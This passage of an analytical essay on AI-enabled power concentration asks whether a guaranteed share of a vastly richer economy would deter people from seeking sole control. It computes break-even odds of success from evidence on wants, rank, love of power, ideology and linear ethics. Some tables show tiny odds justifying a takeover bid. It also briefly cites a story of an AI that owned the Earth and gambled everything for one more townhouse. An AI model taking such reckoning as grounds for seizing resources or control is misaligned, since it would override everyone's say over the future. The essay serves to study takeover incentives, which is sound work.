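| Groom and Maddison, insurance | 2.19 | Above 0.99999999 | 0.94 |

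If failure is ruinous, a person with an η of 1.26 or higher has a strong reason not to make the attempt. If failure leaves $10 billion a year, a person with an η of 1.26 would be justified in trying at slightly worse than even odds of success.

All of these figures come from extending the curves far beyond the data. Layard's chart of American incomes ends at around $150,000 a year. Where a survey recorded only income bands, the researchers assumed that everybody in the top band, including any billionaires, earned one and a half times its lower limit. The highest earnings in the British tax data were about $3 million. The share in the example is more than 30,000 times that, and the whole economy is a million times the share.

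Curves with and without a ceiling look almost the same at ordinary incomes. Layard and colleagues found that a logarithm fitted their data quite well, and the confidence interval for η included 1 in four of the six surveys when each was analysed separately. The two kinds of curve separate only at incomes higher than anyone in the surveys had.

### How much money people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it. Participants answered by choosing between lotteries, with prizes rising in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that all the lotteries had the same odds, so choosing a smaller prize did not improve the chance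 of winning. The largest prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Most Americans asked for at least €95 million (about $100 million), according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. The proportion choosing the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. It was under 20% in Britain and almost 40% in Indonesia.

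No value of η can explain why most people turned down the top prize. On every curve in the table, $100 billion is better than $10 million at the same odds, even if only slightly. The people who chose $10 million must have thought that more money would add nothing, or that a huge fortune would make their lives worse by bringing danger or family quarrels. Either way, they would have no selfish reason to gamble for a larger share. This is the best evidence that many people's selfish wants have a limit.

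The question was hypothetical, however. Some respondents may not have wanted to seem greedy, and most had probably never thought about what they would do with a billion dollars. They were also imagining an ideal life with the goods and medicine they knew.

The minority who chose the top prize tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. Those values are probably more common among founders of large companies than among the public, so the survey may understate the share of potential contenders for sole control who want as much as they can get. Some of this minority may have wanted money mainly for the rank it brings, which no fixed sum can guarantee. People in the minority were also more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, although they did not rank helping others higher among their values.

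The answers don't show that this minority has unlimited wants, as Bain and Bongiorno claim. Someone who picks the largest of eight prizes wants more than the second largest, which was $10 billion. They might be content with $100 billion, which the person in the example receives every year.

Wants might also grow as people get richer. The economist Richard Easterlin used an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. It listed ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, and asked people which they wanted and which they had. Easterlin concluded that wants rose along with incomes, so people remained about two goods short of what they wanted.

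Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full survey of 11,865 people and disagreed. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, adds that Easterlin used selected parts of the data and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income. Only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

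The reanalysis weakens Easterlin's claim considerably, but it does not prove the opposite. Two thirds of the respondents still wanted something they lacked, and a person who owned all ten goods could have wanted others that were not on the list. Bain acknowledges that the list was too short. The share of people who wanted wealth also rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links this to cuts in public services, which left people more dependent on their own money, but a growing range of things to buy could have had the same effect.

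### Longer lives

*Superintelligence 28* summarises Bostrom's point that resources may one day buy time. The point applies most directly to longevity. Someone might reasonably think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000.

Suppose a person values every year of life equally, and the guaranteed share would give them 1,000 years, sole control 2,000, and a failed attempt 40. The break-even probability of success is then 960/1,960, or 0.49. If sole control would give a million years, it falls to about one in a thousand. Such a person could have a strong reason to seize control, however little they cared about luxury.

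These results assume that sole control would buy many more years of life than the share would, which is doubtful. A life that costs $10 million a year would use one ten-billionth of the economy in the example, and the share could pay for it 10,000 times over. Living for a million years would not raise the yearly cost.

A treatment for ageing would be expensive to discover, but it would only have to be discovered once. Billions of people would want it, so companies and governments would have good reason to develop it even if nobody took control. If a person would live equally long with a share of the future or with sole control of it, the prospect of a long life would make them more cautious about trying to take control. An executive who expected 1,000 more good years would lose all of them if the attempt failed and killed him, whereas someone with an ordinary lifespan might lose 40.

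Timing could matter more than cost. An executive who is old or ill might expect the treatment to arrive too late, and might believe that sole control would let them direct the whole economy toward finding it. For this person, success could mean centuries of extra life, while failure might mean losing only a few years. Faster medical research would weaken that motive, as would a credible promise that everyone will have access to the results.

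In the very long run, energy would limit how long anyone could live. A person with all the energy in the solar system could in principle store it and live far longer than a person with a millionth of it. But a millionth of the Sun's output would give about 380 trillion people a megawatt each, roughly 100 times what an average American uses now. One person could live lavishly on a tiny part of it for the five billion years or so that the Sun has left. A larger share would extend that person's life only beyond that point.

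Few people would care about that extra time as much as they care about the next century. Suppose someone gives each year 0.1% less weight than the year before. The first 10,000 years then contain all but about one part in 22,000 of the value of living forever. If the yearly reduction is one part in a million, the first ten million years contain the same proportion. Any steady discount, however small, limits the value of a longer life, and a share that supports enough years brings the person very close to that limit.

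A person who gives every future year equal weight has no such ceiling. Some people think this is the rational attitude, because a pleasure is no smaller for coming later. But after a billion years, the survivor might share no memories, tastes or friends with the person who gambled nearly everything to live that long. To take that gamble, a person has to care about this remote successor as much as about themselves next year.

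### New things to buy

The relationship between happiness and income depends on what money can buy at the time. In 1900, nobody could buy antibiotics at any price. If AI leads to thousands of equally valuable inventions, an income that seems more than enough today might later seem too small.

The estimates of η cannot settle this. Layard and colleagues removed all differences between countries and between years before comparing incomes, so their results come from people who could buy much the same things. They acknowledge that their method cannot show whether happiness stays stable over time, so a ceiling they detect in one year could be higher in the next.

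However, new goods make sole control more attractive only if the share cannot buy them. A new drug that costs $1 million a year adds as much to the life of someone with $100 billion a year as to the life of someone who owns everything. If each new good cost $10 million a year to enjoy fully, the share could pay for 10,000 of them at once. Someone with the share would run out of time to enjoy new goods long before running out of money, since $100 billion a year is more than $11 million for every hour of the year.

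A new good would restore the motive for taking control only if it cost more than $100 billion a year and one person could still enjoy it. A private planet or a simulated world with billions of inhabitants might qualify. An engineer might want to redesign the solar system. Such ambitions are possible, but they have little in common with comfort or health, and many would affect how other people live.

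New goods are a more serious problem for people with small shares. Someone who receives $40,000 a year could easily find that the best new treatments cost more than that, and might then support a leader who promised to seize control and redistribute wealth.

### Copies and descendants

A person has only so many hours in a day, but that limit would disappear if people could copy their minds into computers and run many copies at once, each with its own time and wants. If each copy needed $1 million a year, the share would support 100,000 copies and the whole economy would support 100 billion. For someone who thought twice as many copies were twice as good, utility would be linear in resources, and about a one-in-a-million chance of success could justify an attempt to take sole control.

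A person's reason for wanting copies of themselves determines how many they need. Someone who wants insurance against accidents needs a few, stored in different places. Someone who wants to be a surgeon, a sailor and a composer at the same time needs one for each life, and 100,000 copies would be enough to try nearly all the appealing ones. A person would want 100 billion only if they thought the hundred-thousandth copy was as good an addition as the second, even if it mostly repeated what the others had done.

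Most people probably do not think this way, if Bostrom and his co-authors are right that people would not gamble power over their own life for a small chance of power over ten lives. A few people may feel differently about copies of themselves, especially if they regard each copy's happiness as their own. Their preference would then resemble an ethical view that adds up the good in all lives, except that it would count only their own life and those of their copies.

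Children raise a similar problem even without copying. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* argues that men in particular are hard to satisfy, because they can use extra resources to have more children. This is speculation about evolution, and very rich men today have far fewer children than they could afford. Still, a person might want every descendant to be rich. If a family doubled in size every 30 years and each member received $1 million a year, a fixed income of $100 billion a year would be enough for about 500 years. An income that grew by more than 2.4% a year would always be enough.

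People could also change what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a future in which some people remain basically human while others enhance themselves or move into computers and modify their own minds. It argues that people agree about health and wealth today largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of both, their deeper aims may diverge sharply. One person might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss, which could require few resources, while another might acquire a goal that no amount of resources would satisfy. An executive who expected to change in this way could not be sure that a share that satisfies them now would satisfy them later.

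## Rank, power over others and ideology

A person can enjoy comfort, good health and a very long life without caring much how other people live. Other goals depend on what everyone else has or does, and a larger economy may not help achieve them. Someone might want to be the richest person alive, to give orders that others must obey, or to make the whole world follow one religion. An income of $100 billion a year could leave any of these wishes unsatisfied.

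### Being ahead of others

John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs makes them feel superior to others. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. He predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would rise between four- and eightfold in a hundred years, and thought that by then people might have satisfied their absolute needs well enough to turn their energies to other things.

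Keynes expected many people to go on pursuing wealth long after they had enough, but he thought others would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. If he was right about the applause, great wealth would bring less status in a very rich society, and people who wanted status would have to look for it elsewhere.

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how much other people have. Economic growth can't give everyone the fastest car, even if it gives everyone a faster one. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved most practical problems, Nick Bostrom considers whether a desire for relative standing could keep people striving for money when they already had everything else it could buy.

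No fixed amount of resources can guarantee first place. Someone with $100 billion a year is first if the next richest person has $99 billion and second if a rival has $101 billion. The wish to be first is insatiable in that sense, but a person who is first is fully satisfied and gains nothing from a wider lead. Only one person can be first, so no division of an economy of any size can satisfy two people who both want to be.

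A guaranteed share secures an amount or a fraction, but not a rank. Bostrom and colleagues think the order of wealth is more likely to change when very advanced AI arrives than in ordinary times. Even the richest people, with perfectly diversified investments, could lose their places to someone whose risky bet paid off. A person now at the top who cares about staying there could therefore see the share as a threat, however large it was.

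How strongly a desire for rank tempts someone towards sole control depends on the people they compare themselves with. The next table gives the break-even probability for a person who cares only about the proportion of a group that they outrank. The last row is for someone who cares only about first place.

| Comparison group | Rank with the share | Rank after failure | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight billion people | 3,000th | Middle | Above 0.999999 |
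| Eleven leading executives | Second | Last | 0.90 |
| Eleven leading executives | Sixth | Last | 0.50 |
| Eleven leading executives, only first place counts | Second | Last | 0 |

Billionaires who compare themselves with all of humanity have almost nothing to gain in rank, because they are already near the top. Those who compare themselves only with a few rivals may have a great deal to gain, and those who consider second place no better than last have no rank to lose if they are not already first.

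The best-known evidence that ordinary people care about rank comes from a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway. According to Harvard Magazine, they questioned 257 staff, faculty and students at the School of Public Health. Respondents chose between having twice as much as everyone else and having double that amount while everyone else had even more. When the question was about income, 48% chose the first option, accepting half the income to be the richest rather than the poorest.

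People care more about rank in some things than in others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, collects later surveys of the same kind. One in Sweden found that people cared a good deal about having a higher income and a better car than others, but much less about having more leisure or a safer car. Another found that people also cared considerably about how their holidays and insurance compared with other people's, though less than about how their houses and cars did. Rank therefore complicates the desire for health and free time less than it complicates the desire for wealth.

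*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes this whole line of evidence, arguing that the answers depend on how researchers design the survey and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Respondents may also have had practical reasons for wanting to be ahead. In a town where everyone else is richer, a family may be unable to buy a house near a good school. A person with $100 billion a year has few worries of that kind, so some of the concern with rank in these surveys would disappear at that income, leaving the desire for rank itself.

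Sole control would put someone first in only some respects. It would make them the richest and most powerful person alive, but not the finest pianist. A ruler might also find it hard to enjoy admiration from people who were afraid to withhold it. Someone who wants to be the greatest scientist of the age, or the most loved public figure, could well be better off with the share.

Rivalry is harder to accommodate when it includes a wish to ruin one's rivals. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1950) listed four human desires that can never be fully satisfied: acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. He thought many men would cheerfully become poor if doing so completely ruined their rivals. Such a person would see a failed attempt at sole control as a partial success if it also brought their rivals down, so the threat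 of losing a fortune would deter them much less than the earlier calculations suggest.

### Power over others

Russell considered love of power the strongest motive in the lives of important men. He told a story about the Prussian general Blücher, who saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814 and called him a fool for having all that and running after Moscow. Blücher's reasoning was the same as in the argument for the guaranteed share. He thought a man with several palaces had little to gain from another conquest and everything to lose, but Napoleon wanted something that palaces could not give him.

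Friedrich von Holstein is an even clearer case. On Russell's account, he controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906 by blackmailing the chancellor and friends of the emperor. He lived in a slum, refused invitations to court and used his secrets only to get the policy he preferred. A larger income would have made no difference to him. Russell believed that only omnipotence could completely satisfy the love of power, and that exercising power strengthens that love. His evidence is a few striking lives, which show that such people exist but not how common they are.

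Much of what people call a desire for power is a desire to run their own lives. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) uses the example of a business owner, who has power (the ability to determine what happens to employees), control (the ability to determine the owner's own outcomes) and autonomy (freedom from other people's interference). A guaranteed share of the future could provide control and autonomy in abundance if it came with secure legal rights.

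An income of $100 billion a year would provide less power over people than its size suggests. It could pay a million employees $100,000 each. But in the economy that Bostrom and his co-authors imagined, everyone receives $40,000 a year without working, so employees could leave whenever they disliked an order. Russell thought that people show their power over others by making them do what they would rather not do. That becomes harder to buy as everyone else gets richer. Automation would also remove much of the reason for employing people at all. An executive who enjoys directing a large staff might lose that pleasure by accepting a share of an economy in which automation has made the staff unnecessary.

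Bostrom and his co-authors claim that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives. They offer no data for this, though it is plausible. Even if it is true, it doesn't show how much people want to rule others. The gamble puts a person's own freedom at risk, so someone who would love to rule nine other people might still refuse it because they value their own freedom even more. Someone with no interest in ruling anyone might refuse it too. Offering people power over others without risking their own freedom would distinguish these two kinds of people.

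#### Is autonomy enough?

Psychologists ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India to find out why people want power. People wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, but not when they experienced it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy, unlike gaining influence, reduced their desire for more power. If the same is true of people who might seize control, giving them secure independence would remove much of their motive. A province to govern or a seat on a world council would be less effective, because these provide influence.

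Influence may also be a poor way of getting autonomy. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined data from several samples and found that people with unusually high influence over others did not have unusually high autonomy. Someone who wanted sole control to be free of other people's demands could therefore be making a mistake. This argument is weaker for advanced AI, because a ruler whose machines did all the work would depend on other people much less than any boss or politician does now.

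Economists have reached similar results by letting people keep or give up the right to make a decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of participants valued this right beyond any benefit it brought them. Pikulina and Tergiman point out that the experiment could not show whether participants liked affecting someone else's pay or disliked having someone else affect theirs. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, measured the two motives separately and concluded that most participants wanted to decide because they disliked interference rather than because they enjoyed power.

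These findings suggest that most people would prefer the guaranteed share. But a takeover needs only one person or a small group, so the minority who would not prefer it matter too.

#### Paying to decide for someone else

Pikulina and Tergiman designed a game to find people who want power over others for its own sake. A player could accept $12.30 each for themselves and another person, or give up as much as $2 for the right to set the other person's payment anywhere from nothing to $16.30. A player might pay for this right out of kindness or spite, so the second part of the game offered the same final payments without the right to choose them. A player who cared about the result would pay again. About 28% of players paid for the right to choose but would pay nothing for the same result without that right.

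The amounts these players gave the other person spanned almost the whole range. They seem to have cared about making the decision and hardly at all about what they decided. Almost nobody behaved this way when the recipient was a charity instead of another player, or when paying meant that a computer would pick the amount at random.

One possible remedy for a dangerous love of power is a simulated kingdom of artificial subjects, which a very rich person could in future rule. The result with charities bears on whether this would work. If people want power over someone real, subjects that only appear to have minds may not satisfy them. Subjects that do have minds might, but creating them for that purpose would raise the same moral objection as ruling people.

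Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, tested the same desire with a different method in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. They first looked for two ways of dividing money between two strangers that a participant liked equally. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between such divisions instead of letting somebody else decide. The choice was private and, apart from the price, did not affect the participant's own earnings, so the participant was paying only for the power to decide.

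Of the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41.4% would pay for the power, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid deciding. Those who wanted the power gave up an average of 8.2% of their money for it. Some of the small amounts in both directions could be mistakes, so the share of people who really love power may be lower than 41.4%. Participants who valued power more also cared less about equality. They were more likely to approve of rule by a strong leader or the army, and less likely to call democracy a good way to govern.

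Both experiments used small sums and gave each participant power over one or two strangers for a few minutes. They show that a sizeable minority have the desire, but not whether it keeps growing as the number of subjects rises into the billions, which the case for sole control depends on heavily. Take an executive who commands 100,000 people and would command eight billion if a bid for sole control succeeded, but nobody but themselves if it failed. An executive who only ever wanted to run a large company already has what they want. If every tenfold increase in the number of subjects is worth the same, the executive already has about half the possible value, and p* is 0.50. If each additional subject is worth as much as the one before, p* is one in 80,000.

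### Wanting everyone to live a certain way

An ideological goal concerns how everyone lives or what the whole world is like. The second part of Pikulina and Tergiman's game suggests a way to tell it apart from love of power. People who love power lose interest when they can have the same result without choosing it, whereas a sincere ideologue would be happy to see someone else bring it about. Laws, persuasion or even a like-minded rival could therefore satisfy an ideologue, but not someone who wants to be in charge. Many leaders want both power and an ideological result, and may not know how they would react if someone else carried out their programme.

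The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Wanting to attend a particular church is personal, while wanting the neighbours to attend it is external. External preferences can be kind, such as a wish that every child has enough to eat, or hostile, such as a wish that members of another race go hungry.

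The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how easily external preferences conflict with freedom. In his example, a prude and another man could each read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man decides what he reads, the prude leaves the book alone and the other man reads it, although both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Sen proved that no general rule for social choice can always respect both individual liberty of this kind and preferences that everyone shares.

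The prude objects to what the other man reads, so printing more copies of the book would not help. The two could sign a contract requiring the prude to read the book and the other man not to, but somebody would have to check that both kept to it in private. An ideological goal that covers private behaviour everywhere may therefore require surveillance everywhere, which is close to sole control.

### The last one per cent

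People who want to end a practice worldwide may differ widely in how much they value partial success. For example, a campaigner against factory farming might be able to accept a guaranteed share and use it to get bans in 99% of the world. The campaigner could instead try to take sole control. Success would end factory farming everywhere, but failure would discredit the cause and leave bans in only 90% of the world. The next table shows how the decision depends on how much the campaigner values bans in 99% of the world.

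| Value of bans covering 99% of the world | p* |
|---|---|
| Every part of the world counts equally | 0.90 |
| Halfway between the 90% result and complete abolition | 0.50 |
| A tenth of the way to complete abolition | 0.10 |
| No better than the 90% result | 0 |

In the last row, controlling nearly all the world is worth no more to the campaigner than controlling most of it, and the value jumps when they gain the last place. The campaigner is in the same position as the AI in Mako Yass's story, which owned the Earth and risked everything for one townhouse. Even a share that achieves nearly everything the campaigner set out to do can leave them with no reason to stop.

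Which row applies depends on why the person objects to the practice. Someone who cares about the animals should regard each one spared as a gain, so 99% achieves most of what they want. (If the number of farm animals keeps growing, the last 1% could still contain billions, and a person who adds up their suffering might never consider it small.) Someone who believes that the practice pollutes the world, or that God will punish everyone for it, may see little value in anything short of abolition. A third person might accept 99% if it would last, but fear that the practice will spread again from the places that keep it. A reliable treaty would reassure that person, so they wouldn't need sole control.

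Abundance can help with some of these goals. Bostrom and colleagues describe a social planner who cares mostly about people who want meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy, the planner permits factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, even a slight concern for animals eventually justifies restricting factory farming. Sufficiently advanced technology could remove the conflict by providing substitutes that give people the meat they want without the farms.

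This works because cruelty is a side effect of something else that consumers want. Technology can't resolve the conflict this way when other people value the practice itself. A person who wants to stop everyone worshipping the wrong god cannot offer believers a substitute for their god. They might pay people to give up the practice, and $100 billion a year would pay for many conversions. But the payments would also encourage others to take up the practice so they could be paid to stop, and some believers would refuse any amount.

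### When people refuse to bargain

Eric Drexler expects abundance to reduce conflict, but he accepts in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that religion, ethnicity and grievance have become causes of war in their own right. Competition for resources may have started many conflicts, and he thinks its effects would last indefinitely even if the competition ended.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict respond to material offers. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about, but some also treated that issue as a sacred value, meaning that they would not compromise on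 it for any benefit to their people. This was true of 46% of the settlers, who were asked about giving up part of the "Land of Israel", and 54% of the students, who were asked about Jerusalem and the right of refugees to return.

Each participant considered one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required a painful concession, such as Israeli withdrawal from 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. The second added a material benefit. For example, the United States would pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years, or each Palestinian family would receive $1,000 a year for ten years. The third replaced the benefit with a symbolic concession by the other side, such as an apology or the recognition of a right.

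Adding a benefit to the deal made participants who did not treat the issue as sacred less hostile to it, as an economist would expect. It made those who did treat the issue as sacred angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concessions, however, roughly halved the odds that a student with sacred values would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers with sacred values by three quarters. Participants did not think these concessions made the deal more likely to succeed, so a better chance of peace does not explain the change.

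The payments were small by the standards of a vastly larger economy. A billion dollars a year was about $140 for each person then living in Israel, and an offer of money from an enemy or its ally can feel like an insult. But some versions offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash, and these also hardened opposition. Participants reported their feelings about imaginary deals and did not have to turn down real wealth. An AI executive who has accepted a share from colleagues is also in a very different position from a refugee considering an offer from Israel. The results are a reason not to present the share as compensation for abandoning a cause. They are weaker evidence that a person with sacred values would refuse a share that came without that condition.

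Sacred values also raise a problem for the break-even formula, which assumes that people weigh their chance of success against what they would lose by failing. Ginges and colleagues write that moral beliefs of this kind can lead people to act whatever their prospects. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of research on the will to fight, warns that payments and punishments could backfire with the most devoted fighters, although it accepts that people do a lot of calculating when they compete for power and resources within and between groups.

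Newer evidence from the same conflict is more encouraging. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in 2022 to rank possible peace deals. Each deal covered eight issues, including settlements, recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, an independent Palestinian state and the status of Jerusalem. Each issue could change or stay as it was, which made 256 combinations. Respondents ranked eight of them and then placed the existing situation in that ranking. The researchers estimated how much each change was worth to each population, and found 55 deals that both populations preferred, on average, to the existing situation.

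Several of the issues were ones that many participants in the earlier experiments had called sacred. The two results are still compatible, because Cavatorta and colleagues assumed in their model that people will trade one issue against another, and they averaged over whole populations. A deal can be popular on average even if a committed minority would fight to prevent it. Majority support is very valuable for a peace treaty, but it gives less protection against a takeover, which a small minority could attempt if AI did most of the work.

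### Laws and separate communities

Many ideological goals do not require anyone to rule the world. Bostrom and colleagues note a general consensus that international law forbids slavery, torture and genocide, and that no treaty can override these prohibitions. Someone who wanted slavery outlawed everywhere has therefore achieved most of that aim through agreement among governments. Someone who insists on complete abolition has not achieved theirs, because forced labour still exists, but better enforcement and greater wealth could reduce it further without giving anyone sole control.

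Agreement works best for goals that most people share or can learn to share. It offers little to someone whose aim would horrify the majority, such as imposing a single religion or banning all religions. That person may see sole control as the only way to achieve the aim, and may be right. People with incompatible aims of this kind also give one another a reason to act first. If two movements each believe that the other would use AI to impose its creed forever, both may attempt a takeover that neither would have wanted if the other did not exist.

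Some goals about how everyone lives give a person reason not to seize control. Someone who wants every community to govern itself would defeat that goal by becoming a ruler nobody could overrule. They might still be tempted to take power briefly and then give it up, but the attempt would violate the principle, and other people could rely only on their promise to step down. A commitment to self-government is another moral reason not to take over, and it can be enough to deter someone whose other preferences are satiable.

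Other ideologies need only a place where their followers can live as they think right. The Amish, for instance, maintain a distinctive way of life in North America without requiring their neighbours to join them. At $1 million per person per year, a share of $100 billion a year would support a community of 100,000 people with its own towns, schools and places of worship. A very rich society could contain thousands of such communities, including some whose members disapproved of each other.

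Not every such wish can be met by building another town. A community may want its children to stay while the children want to leave, and no amount of money will satisfy both. Two communities may also want the same holy place. AI could build an exact replica of Jerusalem's Old City, but believers would not accept it in place of the original. Cavatorta and colleagues asked their respondents about an undivided Old City, with an Israeli capital in Jerusalem's Jewish-majority neighbourhoods and a Palestinian capital in its Arab-majority ones. They also asked about free access to the holy sites for everyone. Arrangements like these let two peoples share a place that no replica can replace, provided that each can accept the other's presence there.

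## Ethical views that value more good lives without limit

Someone could want sole control of the future for other people's sake. They might believe that every additional happy life makes the world better, however many there already are, and that the resources of other galaxies could support an enormous number of such lives. An income of $100 billion a year would meet this person's own needs, but it would achieve almost none of what they value most.

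### Why these views are linear

Total utilitarianism measures the value of an outcome by adding up the wellbeing in all lives. On this view, a thousand good lives are worth ten times as much as a hundred equally good ones. If twice the resources can support twice as many people at the same standard, those resources are twice as valuable.

This holds only if the extra resources support extra people. In a fixed population, wealth usually has diminishing returns for everyone. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, adds that a larger civilisation may gain from specialisation and trade, so value could at first grow faster than resources. But at very large scales, one region of the universe is much like another, and he expects the value a total utilitarian could achieve there to be roughly proportional to resources.

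The online article *Population Ethics* treats the total view as one of five major approaches, some of which are not linear in the number of good lives. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above a fixed minimum in each life, so twice as many good lives are still twice as good. Many person-affecting views hold that creating a happy person does not make the world better, so they give no reason to fill galaxies with people. Average utilitarianism values the average level of wellbeing, which does not rise when more people are added at the same level.

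However, Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that views such as average utilitarianism behave almost like linear ones if the universe already contains a large enough population that human choices cannot affect. Suppose there are B such beings, with average wellbeing b. Adding n people with wellbeing w raises the overall average by

n(w − b) / (B + n).

When n is much smaller than B, doubling n almost doubles the increase. An average utilitarian who believes in vast numbers of aliens could therefore want resources almost as much as a total utilitarian does, if the new lives would be better than the existing average.

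### How much there is to gain

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of nearby galaxies. If each star supported ten billion people, we would lose about 100 trillion potential lives with every second of delay. Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should still care far more about safety than speed, because the resources will last for billions of years. Reducing the risk of losing them altogether by just one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes his advice that reducing such risks should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

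Bostrom and colleagues later put the number of stars within reach at 10^18 to 10^20. Over the remaining lifespan of the universe, these could support about 10^35 biological human lives, or at least 10^58 digital minds. The estimates assume that no other civilisation exists in the observable universe and that self-copying spacecraft can travel at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use higher figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10^22 stars. On a linear view, the difference matters little to someone deciding whether to gamble for everything, because the decision depends on the fraction of the total they would control.

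One millionth of the resources would support about 10^29 biological lives, nearly a billion billion times as many as there have been so far. A total utilitarian who accepted that share would still leave 999,999 of every million possible lives to other people's decisions.

The share would also have to include a claim on space. MacAskill thinks that by default, whichever country or company first reaches resources beyond Earth may keep them indefinitely. If so, even a huge income on Earth would be a tiny part of what a total utilitarian wants. Someone who gives less weight to later lives has much less reason to mind being left out of space. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so even a discount of 0.1% a year would reduce the value of anything that happens there to practically nothing.

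### When other people also do some good

The value of a share depends partly on what happens to the rest. Let s be the share, and let v be the value that other people would produce from each unit of resources, compared with what the holder would produce from it. If sole control is worth 1, accepting the share is worth

s + (1 − s)v.

If the holder expects everyone else's use of resources to produce no value, v is zero and accepting a share of one millionth is worth only s, or 0.000001. If others would produce half as much value per unit as the holder, accepting the same share is worth 0.5000005.

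It might seem that the break-even probability p* would also rise to about a half, but that happens only if failure destroys everything that other people would have achieved. Suppose a failed attempt costs the holder the share and leaves everyone else unharmed. Others then use all the resources, so failure is worth v, and the formula gives

p* = [s + (1 − s)v − v] / (1 − v) = s.

The required chance of success is one in a million however well the holder expects other people to do, unless they expect others to do just as well as they would. Greater confidence in others reduces the gain from success and the loss from failure by the same proportion.

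A real attempt could do a lot of harm, for example by starting a war or pushing rivals to deploy unsafe AI. The next table shows how much this matters for a share of one millionth.

| Value others produce per unit (v) | p* if failure harms nobody else | p* if failure destroys a tenth of the value others would produce | p* if failure destroys all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
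| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

An altruist with linear values therefore has a strong reason for restraint only if they expect both that other people will do well and that a failed attempt to take control would do serious damage.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect v to be low. They call an ethical view "fussy" if few of the likely futures come close to the best one, and they think linear views are very fussy. The best possible use of a given amount of matter and energy may be far more valuable than almost any other use. Even two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. Each might then regard a universe the other designed as mostly wasted, even if it was full of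 free and happy people.

According to Forethought, MacAskill once expected that humanity, if it survived, would achieve less than 1% of its potential, and he now expects 5–10%. The third row of the table is closest to his current estimate. Someone who accepted it and trusted their own values completely would risk everybody's future for a slightly better than one-in-ten chance of ruling it. Most people would find that conclusion appalling, and there are several ways to resist it.

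### Whether value has a ceiling

Linear values cause problems even when nobody is seizing power. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is two happy lives if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total (half of two, a quarter of four, an eighth of eight), so the expected number of lives is infinite. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value should give up any finite number of happy lives for one chance to play.

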